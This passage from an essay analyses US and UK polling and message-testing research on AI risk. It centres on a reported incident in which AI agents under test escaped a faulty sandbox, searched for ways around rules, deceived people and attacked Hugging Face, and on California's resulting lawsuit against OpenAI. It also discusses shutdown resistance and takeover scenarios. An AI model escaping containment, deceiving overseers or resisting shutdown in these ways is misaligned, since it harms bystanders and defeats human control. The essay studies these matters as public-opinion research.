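People who describe the agents as acting on their own aims emphasise the coordination and the cheating. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says the inquiry covered the agents' "behavior and motivations". Some readers went much further. At least one agent had refused to take part after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for the name of the agent that refused, so that people could honour and remember "virtuous agents". Someone who is sure that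 software has no intentions would probably find this request ridiculous, and might then dismiss the rest of the story.

The same facts also describe a test environment that failed. Its 1,200 compartments were supposed to be separate but turned out to be connected, a kind of failure Perrow would have recognised. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks investigators should ask after such an event, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. An engineer could ask these questions about a burst boiler. But METR also wants to know whether agents took steps to deceive people and whether they would have been willing to do worse, and those questions don't apply to a boiler.

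In a third version, the company is at fault. Another LessWrong commenter objected to the restrictive terms OpenAI had set for the investigators' access. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, would get, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after serious incidents. This complaint is about OpenAI's conduct after the attack, but California has since sued the company over the safeguards it had in place beforehand.

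All three versions can be true at once, and a person who denies that AI has intentions can still blame the test environment or the company.

### What the focus groups heard

The research firm Engagious was running focus groups on AI risk while the details were coming out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

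In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, to argue that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July no longer seemed implausible.

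Engagious had expected to win people's trust by talking about problems they already saw, and then to use that trust to introduce catastrophic risks. It had not foreseen that it would need an example of actual harm. The script it now recommends starts with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy, and then tells the Hugging Face story. Next it warns of people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using AI to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ends with six safeguards:

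- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks
- AI companies have to report worrying incidents
- companies must have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips
- states can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- citizens get more say over data centres

In the first round, participants backed all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This may be the most useful result for anyone addressing people who deny machine minds, because it suggests they can be persuaded to support testing and incident reports without first being persuaded about what machines want. It is less surprising than it looks, though, since someone can want a say over a local data centre because of their electricity bill.

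Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives worried more about China getting chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

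Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and it did badly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy, and they did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

The summary is weak evidence that the incident caused the change between rounds. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the leaders or the incident, and it changed other parts of the script too. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI did not think applied to them, with the better-received claim that AI is dehumanising. It also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may by itself have made some sceptics less resistant. Two weeks of news had passed, and the August participants may have been easier to persuade from the start. Focus groups are small, and the summary gives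 neither their size nor any dial scores, so readers cannot tell how large "sizable" was. The summary also omits what participants believed about machine minds.

### Why the leaders' warnings fell flat

The obvious explanation is distrust. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent did not have much, and 3 percent had a lot.

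But distrust does not easily explain why conservatives were harder to convince than liberals. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the people leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Fifty-four percent of Democrats said no, compared with 35 percent of Republicans, most of whom said they didn't know enough to answer. If distrust were the whole story, the warnings should have done worse among liberals. The two parties also started from different places, since 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI in March and only 28 percent of Republicans were. Liberals may simply have needed less convincing. (An experiment by the research group AI Impacts also found that expert opinion made a poor argument.)

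Other people think the warnings have worked. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) interprets a September Politico poll as showing that most Americans believe AI leaders who say their technology could destroy humanity. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the same week. Such polls don't show where people got the idea, and majorities gave similar answers long before this year's warnings. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 percent believed AI could threaten civilisation.

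### Whether national opinion moved

If a real incident makes catastrophe plausible, national polls might show a jump after July 2026. The best comparison is Quinnipiac's question, asked in March and September, on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. "More harm" went from 55 to 53 percent, and "more good" stayed at 34. With 1,397 respondents in March and 1,202 in September, according to *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026), a change would have to be about 5 points to be distinguishable from chance. "More harm" had already risen from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

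Quinnipiac also found that 80 percent were concerned about AI in general in March, and that 73 percent were concerned in September that it could threaten human survival. These were different questions, so the lower figure does not mean that concern fell.

In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of respondents said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since the poll first asked in March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance, and both polls came after the incident. If the rise was real, it had several possible causes. Reuters reported that a researcher had just left Anthropic over fears for humanity's future, and that 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development.

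The share who think AI is developing too fast also seems not to have risen, although the polls compared come from different pollsters and offered different answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent in February. YouGov (2026) reported 71 percent in early May, and a few weeks later majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans gave the same answer. Ortutay and Sanders report 64 percent in the autumn AP-NORC poll. In December 2025, before anyone had heard of the incident, a Fox News survey found that Americans also preferred safety to speed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81 percent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

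Some feelings about AI have changed, but too gradually to credit the change to one event. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in a survey that ended on August 1, 2026. Confidence in AI stayed at 46 percent. In late June, just before the incident, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. That figure had been between 50 and 52 percent every summer since 2023.

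These polls are evidence against a large change in how Americans feel about AI overall. They don't refute Engagious's results, partly because its participants heard the whole story and most Americans probably did not. If three in ten adults had heard a similar account, and it raised the share of them giving some answer by 10 points, the national figure would rise by 3 points, too little for most of these polls to detect.

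The repeated questions also don't measure the belief that Engagious says the incident changed, that an AI catastrophe is plausible. A person could come to believe that and still find AI useful for recipes. The best baseline is a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Repeating the extinction question would be a fairer check, though even a rise might not be due to the incident, since YouGov (2025) had already found growing concern about AI ending the human race the year before.

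### Goals, or harm without them

Engagious does not report whether its participants came to believe that AI has goals. After hearing about Hugging Face, they brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and lawnmowers turn on people. The machines in these films seem to have goals, but participants may have been comparing only the events, without believing that the software resembles the villain. The script had also mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparisons.

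National polls reveal little about whether worry about autonomous agents rose, because Quinnipiac's September question about agents and human misuse has no earlier version to compare it with. California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* describes a May poll of *Epoch Times* readers in which 76 percent agreed that advanced AI will develop objectives that humans did not specify. So some people believed this before the incident, but readers who choose to answer a newspaper's poll don't represent the country.

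As with the description of Corion, words like "escaping" and "deception" may make people see more of a mind in AI. But they could make the story less believable to people who firmly deny that machines have minds.

Deniers can learn something from the incident without changing their minds about machines. It is evidence against Andreessen's assumption that only a thing with wants can be dangerous on its own, because the agents attacked another company without OpenAI's knowledge, whatever was going on inside them. A denier can fairly reply that people set up the exercise, made it about hacking and chose the score, so the incident is poor evidence that AI invents goals from nothing. But that also means software pursuing a score people gave it can harm a bystander whom nobody told it to attack, which is most of what Russell has been warning about.

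A randomised message test could show which version of the story works better. Half the participants would read that agents decided to escape and then deceived their makers. The rest would read that software got through a faulty barrier, entered another company's computers and tried to alter records in a way that could have raised its score.

The two versions could also lead people to want different repairs. Someone who learns only that the barrier was faulty may be satisfied with a stronger one, but a person who learns that the agents spent days looking for ways around the rules may ask whether the next agents will find a gap in the new barrier too.

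## Arguments that companies and governments will fail

The institutional framing is about why companies and governments often don't pay for stronger barriers or check that they work. In the blackout story, the vendor's sales department had a deadline and the regulator had two inspectors for the whole country. A listener can accept this without any view of what goes on inside the software, because a person or an organisation is responsible for every failure.

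The listener must still believe that the software is important enough for its failure to hurt people. Denying that machines have minds doesn't automatically lead someone to accept this framing. Andreessen, for example, thinks existing laws already cover most misuse.

### Racing, weak regulators and nobody to sue

Suppose two vendors sell software to power companies, and a full set of winter tests costs $10 million. The vendors split a $100 million market equally if both test or both skip the tests. If only one skips, it gets to market first and takes $80 million, leaving $20 million for its rival. Skipping also creates a 10 percent chance of a blackout that does $600 million of damage, an expected cost of $60 million. The table shows what a vendor can expect to earn, in millions of dollars, depending on how much of the damage it has to pay for.

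| Share of damage the vendor pays | Both test | It skips, rival tests | It tests, rival skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| A quarter | 40 | 65 | 10 | 35 |
| All | 40 | 20 | 10 | −10 |

A vendor that pays a quarter of the damage earns more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and earn 35 each, though they would have earned 40 each if both had tested. Testing becomes the better choice only when vendors have to pay more than two thirds of the damage.

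In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that races like this are an old problem. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat companies and mines all neglected safety while other people bore the costs, and regulation ended the race by making the companies bear them. They think regulation can do the same for AI. They credit Waymo with a strong safety culture and the best safety record among makers of self-driving cars, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that the opposite happened in social media, partly because it is much harder to prove that a feed caused a particular harm than that a car did.

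Making companies pay for damage doesn't always deter them, though. A vendor worth $200 million can pay for at most a third of a $600 million blackout, so it would still skip the tests. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Regulators could require the tests, provided they know what to ask for and can punish a company that refuses. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that an employer who hires a person has to deal with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while few equivalent rules apply to AI doing the same work. Narayanan and Kapoor think critics exaggerate this gap, because most high-risk industries already have strict rules that apply with or without AI, and state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. But only dozens passed, and the number of bills is little evidence that an inspector could recognise an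 unsafe model.

After an accident, the vendor can blame the utility, the utility can blame the vendor, and both can blame the software. A person who is sure that software has no mind has a good reason to reject the last excuse, since a thing without intentions cannot take the blame for anyone. (Bills in some states that would deny AI legal personhood would also help keep responsibility with people.)

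### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a failure that could happen without a careless company or an accident. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because both depended on people. Someone who buys a cup of coffee usually has the money because an employer needs their work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate.

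If AI does most of this work more cheaply, companies and governments no longer need people to do it. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

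If companies replace workers with AI, governments could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on taxes on their work. Voters could try to resist, but companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that money on influencing politicians and public opinion.

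Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, because people who command few resources might lose access to land, energy and food. The process does not require "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". Someone who denies that any machine could ever have goals can therefore accept the whole argument, which is rare among arguments that AI could cause extinction. They may object to some details, such as the suggestion that AI systems could effectively own themselves, but a speaker can leave those out.

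The harder premise is that AI will outperform people at nearly everything. Dreksler and colleagues found that many people think some jobs require feelings. Anyone who also thinks machines will never have feelings will expect employers and governments to keep needing people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption is questionable, because unrest might disrupt the building of data centres in a country where most people had just lost their wages. But the critique concerns how far the process would go, and people could lose a good deal of influence before anything interrupted it.

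### Serious harm from an ordinary tool

Narayanan and Kapoor reject much of what people usually mean by AI risk. They call AI a tool that people can and should control, compare it to electricity and the internet, and consider superintelligence, as most writers describe it, incoherent. They call catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by AI acting against the intentions of its developers or users, a "speculative" risk. Someone who denies that machines have minds would find much of this view familiar, though holding it is not the same as denying that machines have minds.

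They still expect serious harm, including mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. They attribute these harms to people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests.

One of their examples would suit an audience that thinks of AI as a kind of calculator, because following it doesn't require a theory of machine minds. The company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the checks had partly tested whether it could predict what doctors already knew.

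Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think a gradual loss of human influence could. Their main disagreement is about whether human supervision will remain worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict supervision to lose to faster rivals. Both could be right at different times, because supervisors are worth their wages while they catch expensive mistakes, but not once they mostly add delay.

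AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that we can control AI well enough without making its aims match ours. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test, also counts against part of the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the risk came mainly from how organisations deploy AI, and expected badly behaved systems to fail tests before anyone trusted them with important decisions. But they also recommended monitoring systems closely and giving them only the access they need, and better versions of those precautions might have stopped the attack.

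This view does not imply that AI will stay weak. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the surge strange and suggest that readers won over by the release may not have understood the thesis.

### A lawsuit about a company's duty

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers or obstructs the public. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

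The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately removed or left out protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. The complaint calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", while other accounts name the agents as the attackers.

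If the case goes to trial, the arguments will be about what OpenAI knew, what it promised and what precautions it took, just as a case about a burst reservoir would be about how the reservoir was built. Whether the agents wanted anything doesn't matter.

The state's lawyers do use some mental language, writing that the models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. But they cite this behaviour as a known hazard, like a crack in the reservoir wall. Someone who objects to "deceptive" can replace it with "liable to produce false reports" without changing the company's duty to contain the software.

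The suit also fits the example of the two vendors. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety".

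An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the attack. The reply may help in court, but it isn't reassuring, because it implies that other labs could have a similar accident.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The suit also isn't evidence that the argument persuades people who deny that machines have minds, because Bonta had to choose claims that a state can bring, and those don't depend on a judge's view of AI consciousness.

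### Whom people trust

Americans are ready to believe that AI companies will behave badly. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slow development. Distrust can't be the only reason for this support, because at least 12 percent of adults supported the standards without saying they distrusted the leaders.

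One of those companies, Anthropic (2026), published the largest survey on trust. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Of these, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 19 percent trusted state and local government, 20 percent trusted the federal government, 20 percent trusted international bodies, and 43 percent trusted independent experts.

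Seventy-one percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Even if everyone who trusted the federal government was among them, 51 percent of Americans wanted government involvement without trusting the federal government to make these decisions:

P(want involvement, no trust) ≥ 0.71 − 0.20 = 0.51

Support fell when the questions became more specific. Anthropic asked about eight areas, and a majority wanted the government to have more than a minimal role in only two, privacy and child safety. When people chose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 47 percent included holding companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent included putting safety before growth. Bonta's suit seeks to hold OpenAI liable for harm and accuses it of failing to put safety before growth.

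Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and has proposed mandatory independent testing. But YouGov did the fieldwork, and Anthropic had little reason to invent the finding that 15 percent of people trust companies like it.

Job loss was the most common fear in Anthropic's survey, at 64 percent. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, reported in CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought that AI companies encourage people to use AI in order to replace workers and gain power for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' argument starts with the replacement of workers, so a speaker could begin with a fear most listeners already have, but would need many more steps to get from there to extinction.

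None of these surveys reported separately on people who deny that machines have minds, and neither did the autumn AP-NORC poll that found wide support for keeping AI under human control.

### A poll with the objections built in

Poll questions about safety often mention a rule's benefits and leave out its drawbacks. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey meant to avoid this. The institute calls its research independent, but it campaigns for AI regulation. On June 10 and 11 it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, mostly asking them to choose between two policies, each set against its strongest objection. It also asked about federal oversight in eight wordings, some of which it gave to only part of the sample.

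Across the eight questions, support for oversight ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so this range doesn't show how much wording alone matters.

The clearest results come from questions about bans, in which the institute changed the alternative.

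| Proposed ban | Support when the alternative has no AI rules | Support when the alternative has safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | 63% | 21% |
| Local data centres | 57% | 38% |

Many voters who chose a ban seem to have been objecting to a lack of rules. If campaigners for a ban cite the 63 percent figure, opponents will probably cite the 21 percent figure.

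The strength of the objections is a matter of judgment, and a group that favours regulation wrote them. Voters chose standards over no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, but the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the no-regulation option made users responsible for all illegal activity. An opponent of regulation might have written about small companies that can't afford lawyers. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions, with similar results. This is good evidence that the institute's sample is sound, but YouGov used identical wording, so any slant in the questions would have affected both polls.

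Eighty-six percent of respondents supported a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, but the question only asked them to agree or disagree, without offering an opposing option, and survey respondents tend to agree. The result is still hard to dismiss because the majority was so large, with support from 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans.

The off-switch question may be the most useful in the survey for a speaker addressing people who deny machine minds, because wanting an off switch doesn't imply any particular view of why a machine might need one. People also want off switches on table saws, for example. For the same reason, the answers don't show that 86 percent of voters think AI might resist being switched off.

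### Cheap agreement and distrusted regulators

Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development in its question, but most respondents would expect that burden to fall on companies. A harder question would be whether they would pay $5 a month more for electricity so that an independent laboratory could test the grid's software. Support can also be tested by how voters rank issues, and few rank AI among their top ones.

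People may also conclude that nobody can fix the problem. Many share the doubts of the woman in Engagious's focus groups who asked who regulates the regulators. Two thirds of the people in the CBS News poll thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 percent of the people polled by the University of Pennsylvania thought the government had done too little to regulate it. People can want more regulation and still expect it to fail, but those who do may not write to their senators.

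When asked to choose, the AI Policy Institute's respondents still preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62 to 24 percent. In Anthropic's survey, independent experts received more than twice as much trust as any government body, so a speaker might do even better by proposing that experts run the tests and the government enforce the results.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that blaming companies distracts governments from their own work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call restrictions on AI companies "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risks. They would rather governments help defend hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. This takes money and cooperation between many agencies, which they say the US government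 is bad at. Restricting one company's model also gains little time if others can download a similar model a few months later.

That is a strong argument about misuse, but it applies less well to the Hugging Face attack. The agents got out before anyone had released the models, and only OpenAI could have contained them. Better defences at Hugging Face would have helped, but so would better containment at OpenAI.

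### The honest company

A listener who blames the blackout on a sales deadline may conclude that a vendor without one would have made the software safe. Honest companies run more tests and publish bad results, which can prevent many accidents. But the parcel-routing program would score higher with its off switch disabled no matter who owned it, and even an honest owner would have to think of testing for this and find a remedy that works.

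Gradual disempowerment doesn't require dishonesty. People could end up with little influence even if every company obeyed the law and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because each decision to replace people with AI made sense to whoever made it.

To prevent this misunderstanding, a speaker has to explain that even a well-run company's engineers, with no deadline and a generous budget, can't inspect a model and tell whether it will resist being shut down. Explaining why that matters means discussing what the software might do when someone tries to shut it down, so a speaker who chose this framing to avoid arguments about machine goals may end up in one anyway.

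## Tests that set the framings against each other

A speaker who wants to avoid an argument about machine goals needs to know whether the other framings persuade people at least as well. The cleanest test would describe one disaster and change only its cause, as the four accounts of the blackout do. The biggest studies instead compared different disasters, such as lost jobs and human extinction, and mostly did not specify the cause.

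### Whether arguments change what people believe

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four surveys of the American public that the research group AI Impacts ran in September 2024. The main survey had about 500 people and the others had 70. People first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. The average estimate was 24 percent and the median was 11, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

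In the main survey, the arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Sixty-five percent of people gave the same answer twice, 20 percent (about 100 people) raised theirs, and 15 percent (about 75) lowered it. If those 175 people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time, so the arguments may have had no effect. Some of the movement was certainly noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

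The three arguments that raised estimates of AI risk the most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: people whose aims clash with everyone else's, catastrophic tools, and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including one about AI as a second intelligent species. Someone who denies that machines could ever have goals can accept all three of the leading arguments. The order also fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear people using AI than fear AI agents.

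But only about 45 people read each argument, so two arguments would have to differ by roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. Pooling three arguments on each side would lower that threshold to about 0.24, which is still a large effect for a short text.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI could contribute a great deal to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates, but third from the top for how compelling they found it. On that measure, all eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People who call an argument compelling may only mean that it is clear, or that the subject seems important.

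The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, a result that resembles the poor reception of company leaders' warnings in the Engagious dial tests. The argument's text gave 5 percent as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction, and many participants had started with a higher estimate. A reader of the study suggested that these participants may have believed the experts and lowered their estimates to match.

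Counterarguments seem to matter more than the choice of argument. In the first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. However, it did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and the first round's sample of 40 was very small. Still, someone who is sure that machines can't want anything already has a counterargument in mind, so a test that leaves counterarguments out may exaggerate how well the agency framing would work on them.

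Other studies report much larger changes. Wilson describes a pilot study in which people read an explainer on superintelligence for three minutes, and 52 percent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. That wording suggests that readers rated their own change, which would make the figure hard to compare with estimates taken before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that listeners at a Harvard book talk raised their median estimate from 50 to 70 percent, but they had chosen to attend. By contrast, the AI experts in Field's reading experiment barely changed their views.

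### Which messages people prefer

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared messages with each other and did not measure belief. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans took a MaxDiff test.

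Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. That makes 15,945 questions in all, with 63,780 appearances to share among 18 messages:

1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543

Each message appeared about 3,543 times. A simple score subtracts the times people picked a message as least compelling from the times they picked it as most compelling, then divides by its appearances. For example, a message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score 700 ÷ 3,543, or about +0.20. If people picked at random, each message would get about 886 picks of each kind and score about zero.

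Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero. Some will score below zero even if the whole country finds all of them alarming, so a negative score doesn't mean that a message puts people off.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk all did poorly, with existential risk last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues call it the worst theme "across all demographics" in their abstract.

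Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average considerably. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". An unlucky choice of words could have lowered the existential risk average in the same way.

The ranking can't show whether people rejected the idea of AI with goals. Trippenbach and colleagues mostly describe existential risk as runaway AI or a takeover, which suggests the agency framing, but the term "existential risk" describes the severity of the harm, not its cause. Even if all three messages had been about AI pursuing its own goals, they would have differed from the jobs messages in the size and timing of the harm as well as its cause.

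Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result, none of which involves machine minds. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast exponential growth goes, and struggle to care about things unconnected to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no experiment showing that they apply to AI. They also note a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which alarmed Americans about nuclear war. They argue that many of its viewers remembered bombed cities from the Second World War, and that people have no such memories of an AI takeover.

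A vivid story might partly make up for that. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of several narratives, in which the most compelling was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. It was also about misuse, so the victim, the nerve agent or the human villain could explain why it was the most compelling. Emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk in the Seismic test, but a single sentence about a therapist leaves little room for a story, so the two studies may not conflict.

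American voters also respond to complaints about who gains from AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* compares how many voters agreed with rival statements about AI. The two with the highest net agreement included a complaint that AI is installing "a rich and powerful elite." Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. So his enthusiasm for building AI is not widely shared, though his denial that machines want anything may be. The complaint about elites is close to the institutional framing, but it concerns how AI distributes power, not anyone's failure to test it.

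### Which harms make people act

People can find a message compelling and still not act on it. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, therefore measured willingness to act.

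Its randomised trial, published in March 2026, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored highest on its index of willingness to act, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The top theme scores exactly 100, so the index appears to rate each theme relative to the most successful one. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers did something, or that reading about extinction made anyone less willing to act. A large gap on the index could reflect a modest gap in signatures if most signers would have signed whatever they read.

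The trial was probably precise enough to tell the best themes from the worst. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned eight groups of readers. With 3,467 participants, about 430 would read about each harm, and the difference between two harms would have a margin of error of about ±0.13 standard deviations. The proposal also warned that messages that work in a survey might fail in a real campaign. Signing a petition already on the screen takes much less effort than going to a meeting.

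Another reason to measure action is that the British public already favoured regulation. In Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. A message can't raise that figure much, but it may get some of those people to act.

An online experiment by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, and others supports the result on the environment. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. An argument about electricity use is easy to make to people who deny machine minds because it doesn't assume that machines want anything, but it gives them no reason to test whether a program accepts shutdown.

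Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the Social Change Lab trial. This may make the institutional framing more effective with people who deny machine minds, since it is easier to be angry with a company that skipped its tests than to stay angry with something you think has no mind. The trial can't confirm this, because it compared kinds of harm, and anger might be more common among people who were going to sign anyway.

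Some people object to this whole line of research. The essay *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* complains that organisations are searching for whatever messages will turn people against AI. It discusses a large study by a UK group, apparently the same trial, and notes that warfare and the environment resonated better than extinction. The complaint has some force, because these tests measure whether a message works, not whether it is true, and the decoy about music shows how much the two can differ. But the essay also treats the failure of the extinction message as a welcome defeat for "doomsayers," although a message's score is not evidence about whether the danger is real.

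### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

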